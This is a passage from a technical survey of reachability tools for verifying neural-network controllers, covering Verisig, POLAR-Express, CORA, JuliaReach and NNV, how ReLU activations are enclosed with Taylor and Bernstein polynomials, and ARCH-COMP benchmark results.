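Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of the 17 cases, and Taylor-model Verisig verified 11. ReachNN* verified 9 of the 13 cases it could handle, and NNV verified none. No tool verified B2 with the tanh controller, although Verisig 2.0 verified the same plant with a sigmoid controller in 6 seconds. These failures do not show whether the tanh controller misses its goal.

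Ivanov and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 21 times over Taylor-model Verisig, on B5, and up to 268 times over ReachNN*, on Tora, both with sigmoid controllers and 40 cores. On a single core, these speed-ups fall to about 5 and 161 times. The single-core figure is the fairer measure of preconditioning and shrink wrapping, because Taylor-model Verisig does not run in parallel. ReachNN*, however, used a graphics processor.

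The computation time of 52,021 seconds (over 14 hours) for the racing car is puzzling, because in the journal article Taylor-model Verisig verified pieces of the same width in less than an hour, also with 64 neurons per layer. A different controller might explain the gap, but neither paper compares the two times.

Larger networks remained harder to verify. When Ivanov and colleagues increased the size of the Mountain Car networks, the remainder grew considerably faster between shrink wrappings. They left open which sizes, depths and weights make a network easier to verify.

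### Two properties for one cruise control

Taylor-model Verisig proved the cruise control safe in the journal article but returned Unknown in the *Verisig 2.0* paper, which checks a different property. The journal article requires a safe distance throughout the five seconds, whereas the later paper requires only that two variables end in narrow ranges, 22.81 to 22.87 and 29.88 to 30.02.

The ranges must refer to the cars' velocities, x_2 and x_5, because the leading car starts beyond 90 metres and drives forwards. The later paper labels them x_1 and x_4, which are the cars' positions in its list of benchmarks. Calculating the leading car's speed from the equations confirms that the ranges are velocities. With the journal article's friction coefficient of 0.0001, a leading car that starts at 32 to 32.05 m/s and brakes for five seconds slows to about 22.82 to 22.87 m/s. With the later paper's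 printed value of 0.001, it would slow to about 21 m/s, which is outside the range.

The velocity property requires a much tighter enclosure than the safe-distance property. If the following car stays near 30 m/s, the cars are still about 68 metres apart at the end, while the safe distance is 52 metres, so an enclosure can be several metres too wide and still prove safety. To prove the velocity property, an enclosure must confine the leading car's speed to a range of 0.06 m/s and the following car's to 0.14 m/s. Verisig 2.0's success therefore shows that its enclosures are more accurate, but it does not prove that the cars keep a safe distance.

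### ReLU again

Using Taylor polynomials instead of integration allows more activation functions. Taylor's theorem requires a function to have bounded derivatives up to order k + 1, but the function doesn't have to satisfy a polynomial differential equation. The smooth function that equals e^(−1/z) for positive z and 0 otherwise, which the original construction could not handle, would therefore fit. Even ELU with α = 1 has a valid linear expansion, because its slope changes at a rate of at most 1. On an interval that extends r on either side of the midpoint, the error is at most r²/2.

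Taylor expansion works for ReLU only if the interval of the pre-activation z excludes zero. The expansion is z on [0.5, 1.5] and 0 on [−1.5, −0.5], with zero remainder in both cases.

The interval [−1, 2] has midpoint 0.5, where ReLU has the value 0.5 and the slope 1, so the linear expansion is again z. At z = −1, this gives −1 instead of 0. ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so a tool that ignored the theorem's conditions would add a remainder of zero and could "prove" an unsafe controller safe. If the midpoint is zero, the linear expansion cannot be computed because ReLU has no derivative there.

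Other methods can still give a correct bound. For example, ReLU lies between z and z + 1 on [−1, 2]. But the error of such an enclosure shrinks slowly as the interval narrows. Because max(0, rz) = r · max(0, z) for any positive r, the best polynomial of a given degree on [−r, r] has an error proportional to r. Halving the interval therefore halves the error, whereas for the sigmoid and a polynomial of degree 2, it reduces the error bound to about an eighth.

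In the conclusion of the journal article, Ivanov and colleagues suggest replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as Swish, then applying the Taylor method. Swish, z·σ(βz), lies below ReLU by at most 0.28/β, so adding an interval of that width to each neuron's output would make the proof valid for the original network. A larger β narrows this interval but makes the function bend more sharply near zero. With β = 100, the gap is at most 0.0028, but the second derivative at zero is 50, so the Taylor remainder is small only on very short intervals.

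### Successors up to 2026

Ivanov's group has continued to develop Verisig. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) applies it to controllers that have no neural network. At every reading, the controller improves its planned commands by a fixed number of gradient-descent steps, each of which changes the commands slightly in the direction that lowers a cost. In the automaton, each step has its own mode without continuous motion, as each network layer does in Taylor-model Verisig.

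The planned commands add many variables, and Le and colleagues report that the box version of shrink wrapping introduces too much error in high dimensions. Their new version keeps the polynomial and converts only the remainder. A remainder [a, b] becomes (a + b)/2 + e(b − a)/2, where e is a new variable between −1 and 1, with no loss of precision. Before the command reaches the plant, the tool bounds all terms that contain such variables and adds the bounds to the remainder, which keeps the plant's polynomials small.

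The method took 4,237 seconds to verify about five seconds of motion for a planar quadcopter, and 19,570 seconds to do the same for a cart-pole. The starting sets were tiny. For example, the quadcopter's initial position could vary by only a hundredth of a millimetre in each direction. There is no activation function to restrict here, but smoothness still matters. The quadcopter's model limits the thrust with a tanh, which is smooth, whereas a hard limit would have the same kind of corner as ReLU.

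*RINO*, by Goubault and Putot, requires differentiable activation functions, which excludes ReLU, because its method evaluates how the outputs change with the inputs and initial conditions. It computes both an outer approximation of the reachable states and an inner one, which contains only states the system can actually reach. If the inner approximation contains an unsafe state, the system is certainly unsafe, whereas Verisig would only return Unknown.

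*POLAR-Express* (2023) is closest to Verisig 2.0, since it also passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer, but it accepts any continuous activation function, including ReLU. In its own comparison with six other tools, it was the fastest and produced the tightest enclosures. Its success with ReLU shows that Taylor models require a smooth network only if the method derives each neuron's polynomial from the neuron's derivatives.

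## How ReLU controllers are verified instead

A hybrid automaton with two guards per neuron represents a ReLU controller exactly, but the number of branches can become unmanageable. Most tools therefore allow a small error around the corner at z = 0. They replace each neuron, or the whole network, with an approximation that is easier to compute, and add a bound on the error. The result also depends on how well a tool preserves the link between the plant's state and the command.

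### Smoothing the corner

Swish, the smooth replacement that Ivanov and colleagues suggested, lies below ReLU by at most 0.28/β. To derive this bound, take the difference between ReLU and z·σ(βz). For positive z, it is z(1 − σ(βz)), and for negative z it is −zσ(βz). Both are equal to

|z|/(1 + e^(β|z|)).

With x = β|z|, this becomes x/(1 + e^x), divided by β. The fraction x/(1 + e^x) is largest at x = 1.28, where it is about 0.28.

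Softplus with sharpness β is ln(1 + e^(βz))/β. It exceeds ReLU by ln(1 + e^(−β|z|))/β, which is largest at z = 0, at (ln 2)/β, or about 0.69/β. Keeping the gap below 0.001 requires a β of about 280 for Swish and about 690 for softplus. The second derivative at zero is then about 139 for Swish (β/2) and 173 for softplus (β/4), so Swish curves slightly less there for the same accuracy.

These bounds apply to one neuron, and the errors grow from layer to layer. Let δ be the largest gap for a single neuron, and let W be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron. If a layer's outputs are wrong by at most e, the next layer's pre-activations are wrong by at most W·e. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the next layer's outputs are wrong by at most δ + W·e.

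With three hidden layers and W = 4, the error is at most δ after the first layer, 5δ after the second and 21δ after the third. A linear output layer with the same W raises the bound to 84δ. With β = 100, δ is 0.0028, so the command can be wrong by up to 0.23. Reducing this bound to 0.01 requires a β of about 2,300.

This is a worst case that assumes every error has the most damaging sign and every neuron is near its corner. At z = 0.1 and β = 100, the gap is less than 0.000005, so a tool that tracks each neuron's range can often add much less than δ.

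### Why a sharper function is harder to expand

Taylor-model Verisig would replace Swish with a Taylor polynomial. Around zero, the expansion starts with

z/2 + βz²/4 − β³z⁴/48.

The fourth derivative of Swish is at most β³/2 in magnitude, so stopping after the quadratic term gives an error of at most β³r⁴/48 on the interval [−r, r]. For β = 100, this bound is 0.0002 if r = 0.01, but 2.1 if r = 0.1. Swish ranges from about −0.003 to 0.1 on the wider interval, so the enclosure is useless there. Adding higher-degree terms does not help on that interval, because the Taylor series around zero converges only for |z| < π/β, or about 0.031.

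Reducing β reduces the Taylor error but increases the smoothing error. For a quadratic polynomial around zero on [−1, 1], the Taylor bound is β³/48, and the smoothing error is 0.14/β in each direction once the polynomial is shifted to the middle of the gap. Their sum is smallest at β = 1.2, where it is about 0.15, so this calculation cannot enclose ReLU on that interval more tightly than about ±0.15.

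### What a proof about the smoothed network covers

Suppose the braking car's command is u = −5 · max(0, z), with the earlier pre-activation z = 0.05s + 0.1v − 2. At 20 metres and 10 m/s, z is zero and the car does not brake yet. If the model replaces ReLU with softplus (β = 10), the neuron outputs 0.069 and the modelled car brakes at 0.35 m/s². The modelled car brakes harder than the real one at every position and velocity, so it may stop before the wall when the real car does not.

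A proof about the softplus car therefore applies to the ReLU car only if the tool adds the interval [−0.069, 0] to the neuron's output at every reading. Swish would make this car brake less than the ReLU car, so the error would be on the safe side. But most networks have both positive and negative weights, so neither softplus nor Swish is reliably conservative.

Alternatively, an engineer could install the Swish network in the car. The proof would then need no correction, but someone would have to test whether the car still drives well with the new controller.

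### Bernstein polynomials

A tool can also enclose ReLU with a polynomial directly, without derivatives. Bernstein polynomials need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. For a function f on the interval [a, b], the Bernstein polynomial of degree k is the sum of the terms

f(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · x^i · (1 − x)^(k−i), for i = 0, 1, …, k,

where x = (z − a)/(b − a) runs from 0 to 1 across the interval. The factors after f are never negative and add up to 1, so the polynomial is a weighted average of the k + 1 values.

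For ReLU on [−1, 1] and degree 2, the points are −1, 0 and 1 and the values are 0, 0 and 1. Only the last term remains, which gives

p(z) = (z + 1)²/4.

This polynomial equals ReLU at both ends of the interval and lies above it in between. The same is true for other intervals and degrees because ReLU is convex, and a weighted average of a convex function's values is never less than its value at the same weighted average of the points.

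*POLAR-Express* proves that the distance between p and ReLU is largest at the corner. The polynomial is convex as well, with a slope of at least 0 at the left end and at most 1 at the right end. Left of zero, ReLU is flat and p rises, so the distance grows. Right of zero, ReLU has slope 1 and p is no steeper, so the distance shrinks. ReLU therefore lies between p − p(0) and p. Shifting the polynomial down by half of p(0) centres the enclosure:

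p(z) − p(0)/2 ± p(0)/2.

On [−1, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 is p(z) = (z + 1)²/4. Since p(0) is 0.25, the enclosure of ReLU is p(z) − 0.125 ± 0.125. The best pair of parallel lines, z/2 and z/2 + 0.5, gives ±0.25. On [−1, 2], the lines z and z + 1 gave ±0.5, while the Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 gives ±0.22.

Raising the degree of a Bernstein polynomial reduces the error slowly. On [−1, 1], the error is ±0.094 at degree 4 and still ±0.049 at degree 16. Other polynomials are more accurate for their degree. For example, (z² + z)/2 + 1/16 has degree 2 and encloses ReLU to ±0.0625 on the same interval. The advantage of Bernstein polynomials is that they have a simple formula for every interval, with an exact bound on the error.

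If the interval bounding a neuron's input z does not contain zero, POLAR-Express replaces the ReLU with z when the interval is positive, and with 0 when it is negative, with no remainder. Only neurons whose interval contains zero add new error.

### From the whole network to single neurons

ReachNN, the predecessor of ReachNN*, applied Bernstein polynomials to closed loops in 2019, but it approximates the entire network with one polynomial in all its inputs. This works for any network whose output changes at a bounded rate, whatever its layers. With degree 2 in each of n inputs, the polynomial has 3^n coefficients, and each requires an evaluation of the network, so two inputs need 9 evaluations and twelve need 531,441. Bounding the approximation error takes further samples and a bound on how fast the network's output can change. According to Schilling and colleagues, estimates of this rate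 tend to be too high, which makes the error bound larger.

*POLAR* approximates each neuron separately instead of the network as a whole. It passes Taylor models from layer to layer, as Taylor-model Verisig does, but approximates each neuron's activation function with a Bernstein polynomial in one variable. A polynomial of degree k needs only k + 1 values of the activation function, however many inputs the network has.

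To bound the error, POLAR divides the neuron's interval [a, b] into m equal cells and compares the polynomial with the activation function at each cell's midpoint. It takes the largest difference and adds L(b − a)/m, where L bounds the slope of the activation function, to account for the points between samples. For ReLU on [−1, 1] with degree 2 and 100 cells, this gives an error bound of ±0.265. The newer formula in POLAR-Express gives ±0.125 without sampling. On one ReLU benchmark, the change reduced the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds and tightened the enclosures.

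POLAR also uses Bernstein polynomials for sigmoid and tanh. The paper wrongly claims that they are always more accurate than Taylor expansions of the same degree. For f(z) = z² on [−1, 1], the Taylor polynomial of degree 2 is exact, while the Bernstein polynomial is (1 + z²)/2, which is off by 0.5 at zero. For sigmoid and tanh neurons, POLAR-Express computes both a Bernstein and a Taylor polynomial and keeps the one that leads to less overestimation after inserting the incoming Taylor model. It can't choose earlier because the polynomial also determines how much of the incoming remainder passes through.

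The POLAR paper illustrates its method with a small sigmoid network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. It reports that remainders from basic Taylor arithmetic reach about 10^23 in the first hidden layer, whereas Bernstein polynomials enclose the output with a remainder of ±0.132. The first number is weak evidence about Taylor polynomials in general. The sigmoid's third derivative is never more than 1/8 in magnitude, so a degree-2 expansion has an error of at most r³/48 on an interval of radius r. An error of 10^23 would require r to exceed 100 million. Verisig's way of bounding the derivatives would avoid such large remainders.

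### Delaying the wrapping of remainders

POLAR and POLAR-Express use symbolic remainders to limit the growth of remainders. They store each remainder interval together with the matrix that the following layers apply to it, and compute an actual interval only at the end. Verisig 2.0 instead rotates the coordinates at every layer.

This removes the error completely for the rotating square, whose enclosure grew 256-fold over eight turns. If the tool multiplies the eight rotation matrices first, it gets the identity matrix, which leaves the original square unchanged.

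In a network, the matrix for each layer combines the weights with the linear coefficients of the neurons' polynomials. The tool still handles the nonlinear terms with ordinary interval arithmetic, so some wrapping remains. At each new layer, it must also update the matrices of all earlier remainders, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Passing sets through the network

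Another family of methods computes the set of possible outputs with geometric shapes. Each of NNV's star sets consists of a centre c, some direction vectors v_1, …, v_m and linear constraints on the coefficients α_1, …, α_m. It contains all points

c + α_1v_1 + … + α_mv_m

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. A layer's weights and biases change only the centre and the vectors, so this step is exact.

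When the input z of a ReLU neuron can be positive or negative, NNV can split the star in two. One part adds the constraint z ≥ 0 and sets the neuron's output g to z, while the other adds z ≤ 0 and sets g to 0. This is exact, but the number of stars can double at every such neuron, as it does with guards. NNV can also keep a single star and enclose g in a triangle. On [−1, 1], the triangle is given by g ≥ 0, g ≥ z and g ≤ (z + 1)/2. Its area is 0.5, which is half the area of the strip between the two parallel lines and the same as the area of the degree-2 Bernstein enclosure.

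Zonotopes are simpler because their coefficients range independently from −1 to 1, with no further constraints. They take little computation to process, but they cannot represent the triangle, so a zonotope method uses the strip and adds a direction vector for every undecided neuron.

Neither shape is limited to ReLU. The difficulty for closed loops arises when the set of commands returns to the plant.

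### What happens when the link is lost

Suppose a car follows the rule u = 7 − v, which steers it towards 7 m/s, and reads its velocity every half second. If v is between 9 and 11 m/s, u is between −4 and −2 m/s². Half a second later, the new velocity is

v + 0.5(7 − v) = 3.5 + 0.5v,

which lies between 8 and 9 m/s. The range has shrunk from 2 to 1 m/s because faster cars brake harder.

Now suppose the tool for the plant receives only the interval [−4, −2] for the command. It has to combine every velocity with every command, so it computes a new velocity between 7 and 10 m/s. This range is 50% wider than the previous one, while the true range has halved. After five readings, the true range is 0.06 m/s wide and the computed one is about 15 m/s wide, even though the analysis of the network was exact each time.

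POLAR-Express distinguishes range methods, which compute only the set of possible values, from functional methods, which also record how those values depend on the initial state. Verisig's single automaton gives a functional enclosure.

For nonlinear plants, NNV passes its star sets to CORA, a tool that represents states with variants of zonotopes. NNV loses dependencies in this conversion, and according to Schilling and colleagues, such a conversion discards them in every control period.

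Their own method joins Taylor models for the plant to zonotopes for the network and tries to lose less in between. Take the Taylor model from their example:

1.7 − 0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 0.6x_1²,

1.2 + 0.3x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 0.6x_2²,

with x_1 and x_2 between −1 and 1. The linear part fits into a zonotope exactly. Each quadratic term lies between 0 and 0.6, so the method replaces it with 0.3 ± 0.3. The zonotope is therefore

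2 − 0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2 ± 0.3,

1.5 + 0.3x_1 + 0.8x_2 ± 0.3.

The zonotope no longer captures the dependence of the quadratic terms on x_1 and x_2. Schilling and colleagues use the term "structured zonotope" for this form, which has one square matrix and one box. A structured zonotope can be converted exactly back into a Taylor model, with the box as the remainder.

After the network has processed the zonotope, the algorithm keeps the plant's original Taylor model and replaces only the command. The car's position and velocity therefore stay linked and keep their quadratic terms. The new command is a set with its own variables, so its link to the velocity is lost. Despite this loss, in 2021 the method was the first to analyse all benchmarks in the annual competition for such tools. It is implemented in JuliaReach.

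Sherlock preserves more of the link between the plant's state and the controller's command. It fits a polynomial to the outputs of a ReLU network by regression and bounds the polynomial's error with a separate analysis of the network's output range. Flow* then uses the polynomial as the controller, so the command remains a function of the plant's state, although the error interval weakens the link. Sherlock needs a box of inputs, so the error bound must also hold for combinations of position and velocity that the car never reaches. According to Schilling and colleagues, the method can be precise for small input sets, but it needs a network with few inputs and a polynomial of low degree, and it has to analyse each output separately.

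### POLAR-Express against six other tools

The POLAR-Express paper uses six tools for comparison. One is a baseline that combines Flow* with α,β-CROWN, a fast verifier for networks on their own, and passes only intervals between them. The table counts how often each tool proved or disproved the property. It leaves out Mountain Car and the quadrotor with eight actions, for which some tools have no result.

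| Tool | Networks with ReLU, 12 cases | Sigmoid and tanh networks, 16 cases |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 12 | 16 |
| CORA | 12 | 13 |
| JuliaReach | 8 | 10 |
| Verisig 2.0 | not applicable | 12 |
| RINO | not applicable | 12 |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | 0 | 2 |
| NNV | 0 | 0 |

CORA's count needs a qualification because its enclosures and simulated runs differed from those of the other tools on a three-variable plant used in two of the ReLU cases. On a 12-variable quadrotor, its enclosures also did not contain the simulated runs, so they were not valid overapproximations.

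POLAR-Express handled ReLU more easily than the smooth activation functions. On the first benchmark, where the networks had two layers of 20 neurons, it took 0.17 seconds on a single thread for the ReLU network, 1.1 seconds for the sigmoid network and 2.7 seconds for the tanh network. This is probably because it has a direct formula for ReLU's error but still needs sampling for the other activation functions.

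Verisig 2.0 produced almost the same enclosures as POLAR-Express on the small plants but took much longer. It needed 1,980 seconds for the cruise control, while POLAR-Express needed less than 3. Verisig 2.0 also proved the quadrotor with eight actions safe, but it took 961 seconds and POLAR-Express took 13. Verisig 2.0 returned Unknown on the other three plants with five or more variables.

The α,β-CROWN baseline's results fit the car example. The verifier bounds a network's outputs quickly and quite tightly, but the intervals don't record how those outputs depend on the plant's state. The growing enclosures also slow down Flow*, and the baseline ran for half an hour on the cruise control without producing an answer.

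The POLAR-Express team ran this comparison and chose the settings for all tools. Their cruise-control benchmark also required the system to reach a target set. JuliaReach and NNV returned Unknown for that property, but in the annual competition both later proved that the car keeps a safe distance. The results in the table therefore depend on the chosen properties as well as on the tools. POLAR-Express was the only tool that could verify the quadrotor with 12 variables, and it took almost nine minutes.

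### The tools in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition takes place at the ARCH workshop. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the eighth edition, with 12 benchmarks and four tools:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets, for both the network and the plant.
- CROWN-Reach bounds the network's outputs from above and below by linear functions of its inputs. It combines these with Taylor models from Flow* and splits the initial set where necessary.
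- immrax computes how the bounds of the reachable set move over time, using linear bounds for the network.
- JuliaReach uses the combination of Taylor models and zonotopes by Schilling and colleagues.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the same four tools and NNV, which did not take part in 2026. CROWN-Reach and immrax are the newest of the five. The developers of CROWN-Reach were still preparing a paper on its algorithm in 2026, and immrax first competed in 2025.

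None of these tools converts neurons into differential equations. Sasaki and colleagues mention Verisig only as an earlier participant. CROWN-Reach still uses Flow*, but only to compute the plant's motion. immrax solves differential equations for the whole closed loop, but they describe how the bounds of the reachable set change over physical time, not how neurons change over a proxy time.

CROWN-Reach is further evidence that the interface matters. It builds on the same verifier as the unsuccessful baseline in the POLAR-Express paper, but it preserves the link between the command and the plant's state by bounding the command with linear functions of that state. It reached a definite answer in 21 of the competition's 23 cases. The link does not explain the whole improvement, because splitting the initial set also helped and some of the benchmarks were different.

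CORA also decided 21 cases, although it proved one of them only for a smaller initial set. JuliaReach decided 15 and immrax 6. The competition does not rank the tools, and not every tool attempted every case.

### Results for ReLU controllers

Several benchmarks have ReLU controllers. In Tora, a rotating weight has to keep an oscillating cart within fixed limits for 20 seconds. In the navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 6 seconds. Each of its two controllers has two ReLU layers of 64 neurons and a tanh output. VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The NNV times are from 2025, and the other times are from 2026.

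| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tora, ReLU controller | 9 s | 3 s | – | 66 s | 25 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | – | not verified | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 s | 22 s | 33 s | 8 s | 405 s |
| VerticalCAS, cases decided | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | – | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Splitting the initial set is still important. For the Tora benchmark, CROWN-Reach divided it into 12 pieces and JuliaReach into 240. JuliaReach took 232 seconds on Tora a year earlier, before its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries.

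The navigation task compares two controllers with the same kind of network, one trained by standard reinforcement learning on individual states and a robust one trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the robust controller, compared with 640 for the standard one. For this task, the training method mattered more than the choice between these two tools.

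VerticalCAS has nine ReLU networks, each with five layers of 20 neurons. Every second, one of them computes a score for each of nine instructions to the pilot, such as "do not climb", and the system issues the one with the highest score. This choice could cause the same branching as the quadrotor's eight actions. CROWN-Reach avoids the branching by proving at each step that only one instruction can have the highest score.

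The original VerticalCAS problem also lets the pilot choose among several accelerations. The competition lets tools fix this choice at either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. With four initial climb rates, this gives the eight cases in the table, of which three are safe and five are unsafe. To show that a case is unsafe, CORA first simulates random runs, then confirms any violation with a reachability computation, because a simulation alone is not rigorous.

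The results for immrax apply to a slightly different system, because immrax assumes that the network reads the state continuously, while the other tools hold each command until the next reading. This difference can change the correct answer. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the sampled controller brings a pendulum into its safe range in time, but immrax found a run with continuous readings that arrives too late. The immrax result for a second benchmark, the attitude control of a rigid body, is unclear because the report lists the property as violated in its table but as verified in its text.

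### What remains unsolved

Sasaki and colleagues report that the four tools verified, falsified and left undecided essentially the same cases as in 2025. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

The hardest benchmarks are difficult for reasons other than ReLU. In one, a spacecraft with a tanh controller approaches another spacecraft. Its speed limit is a function of the distance between them that involves a square root, and no tool has proved that it stays below the limit from the full initial set. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of initial velocities was halved. POLAR-Express had earlier verified a version with a much smaller range of positions and a single initial velocity.

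The other is a pole balanced on a cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the property concerns the period from 8 to 10 seconds after the start, so an enclosure has to pass through the network about 500 times. CORA proved the property only after reducing the initial range of every variable to 40 per cent of its width. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the enclosures too large.
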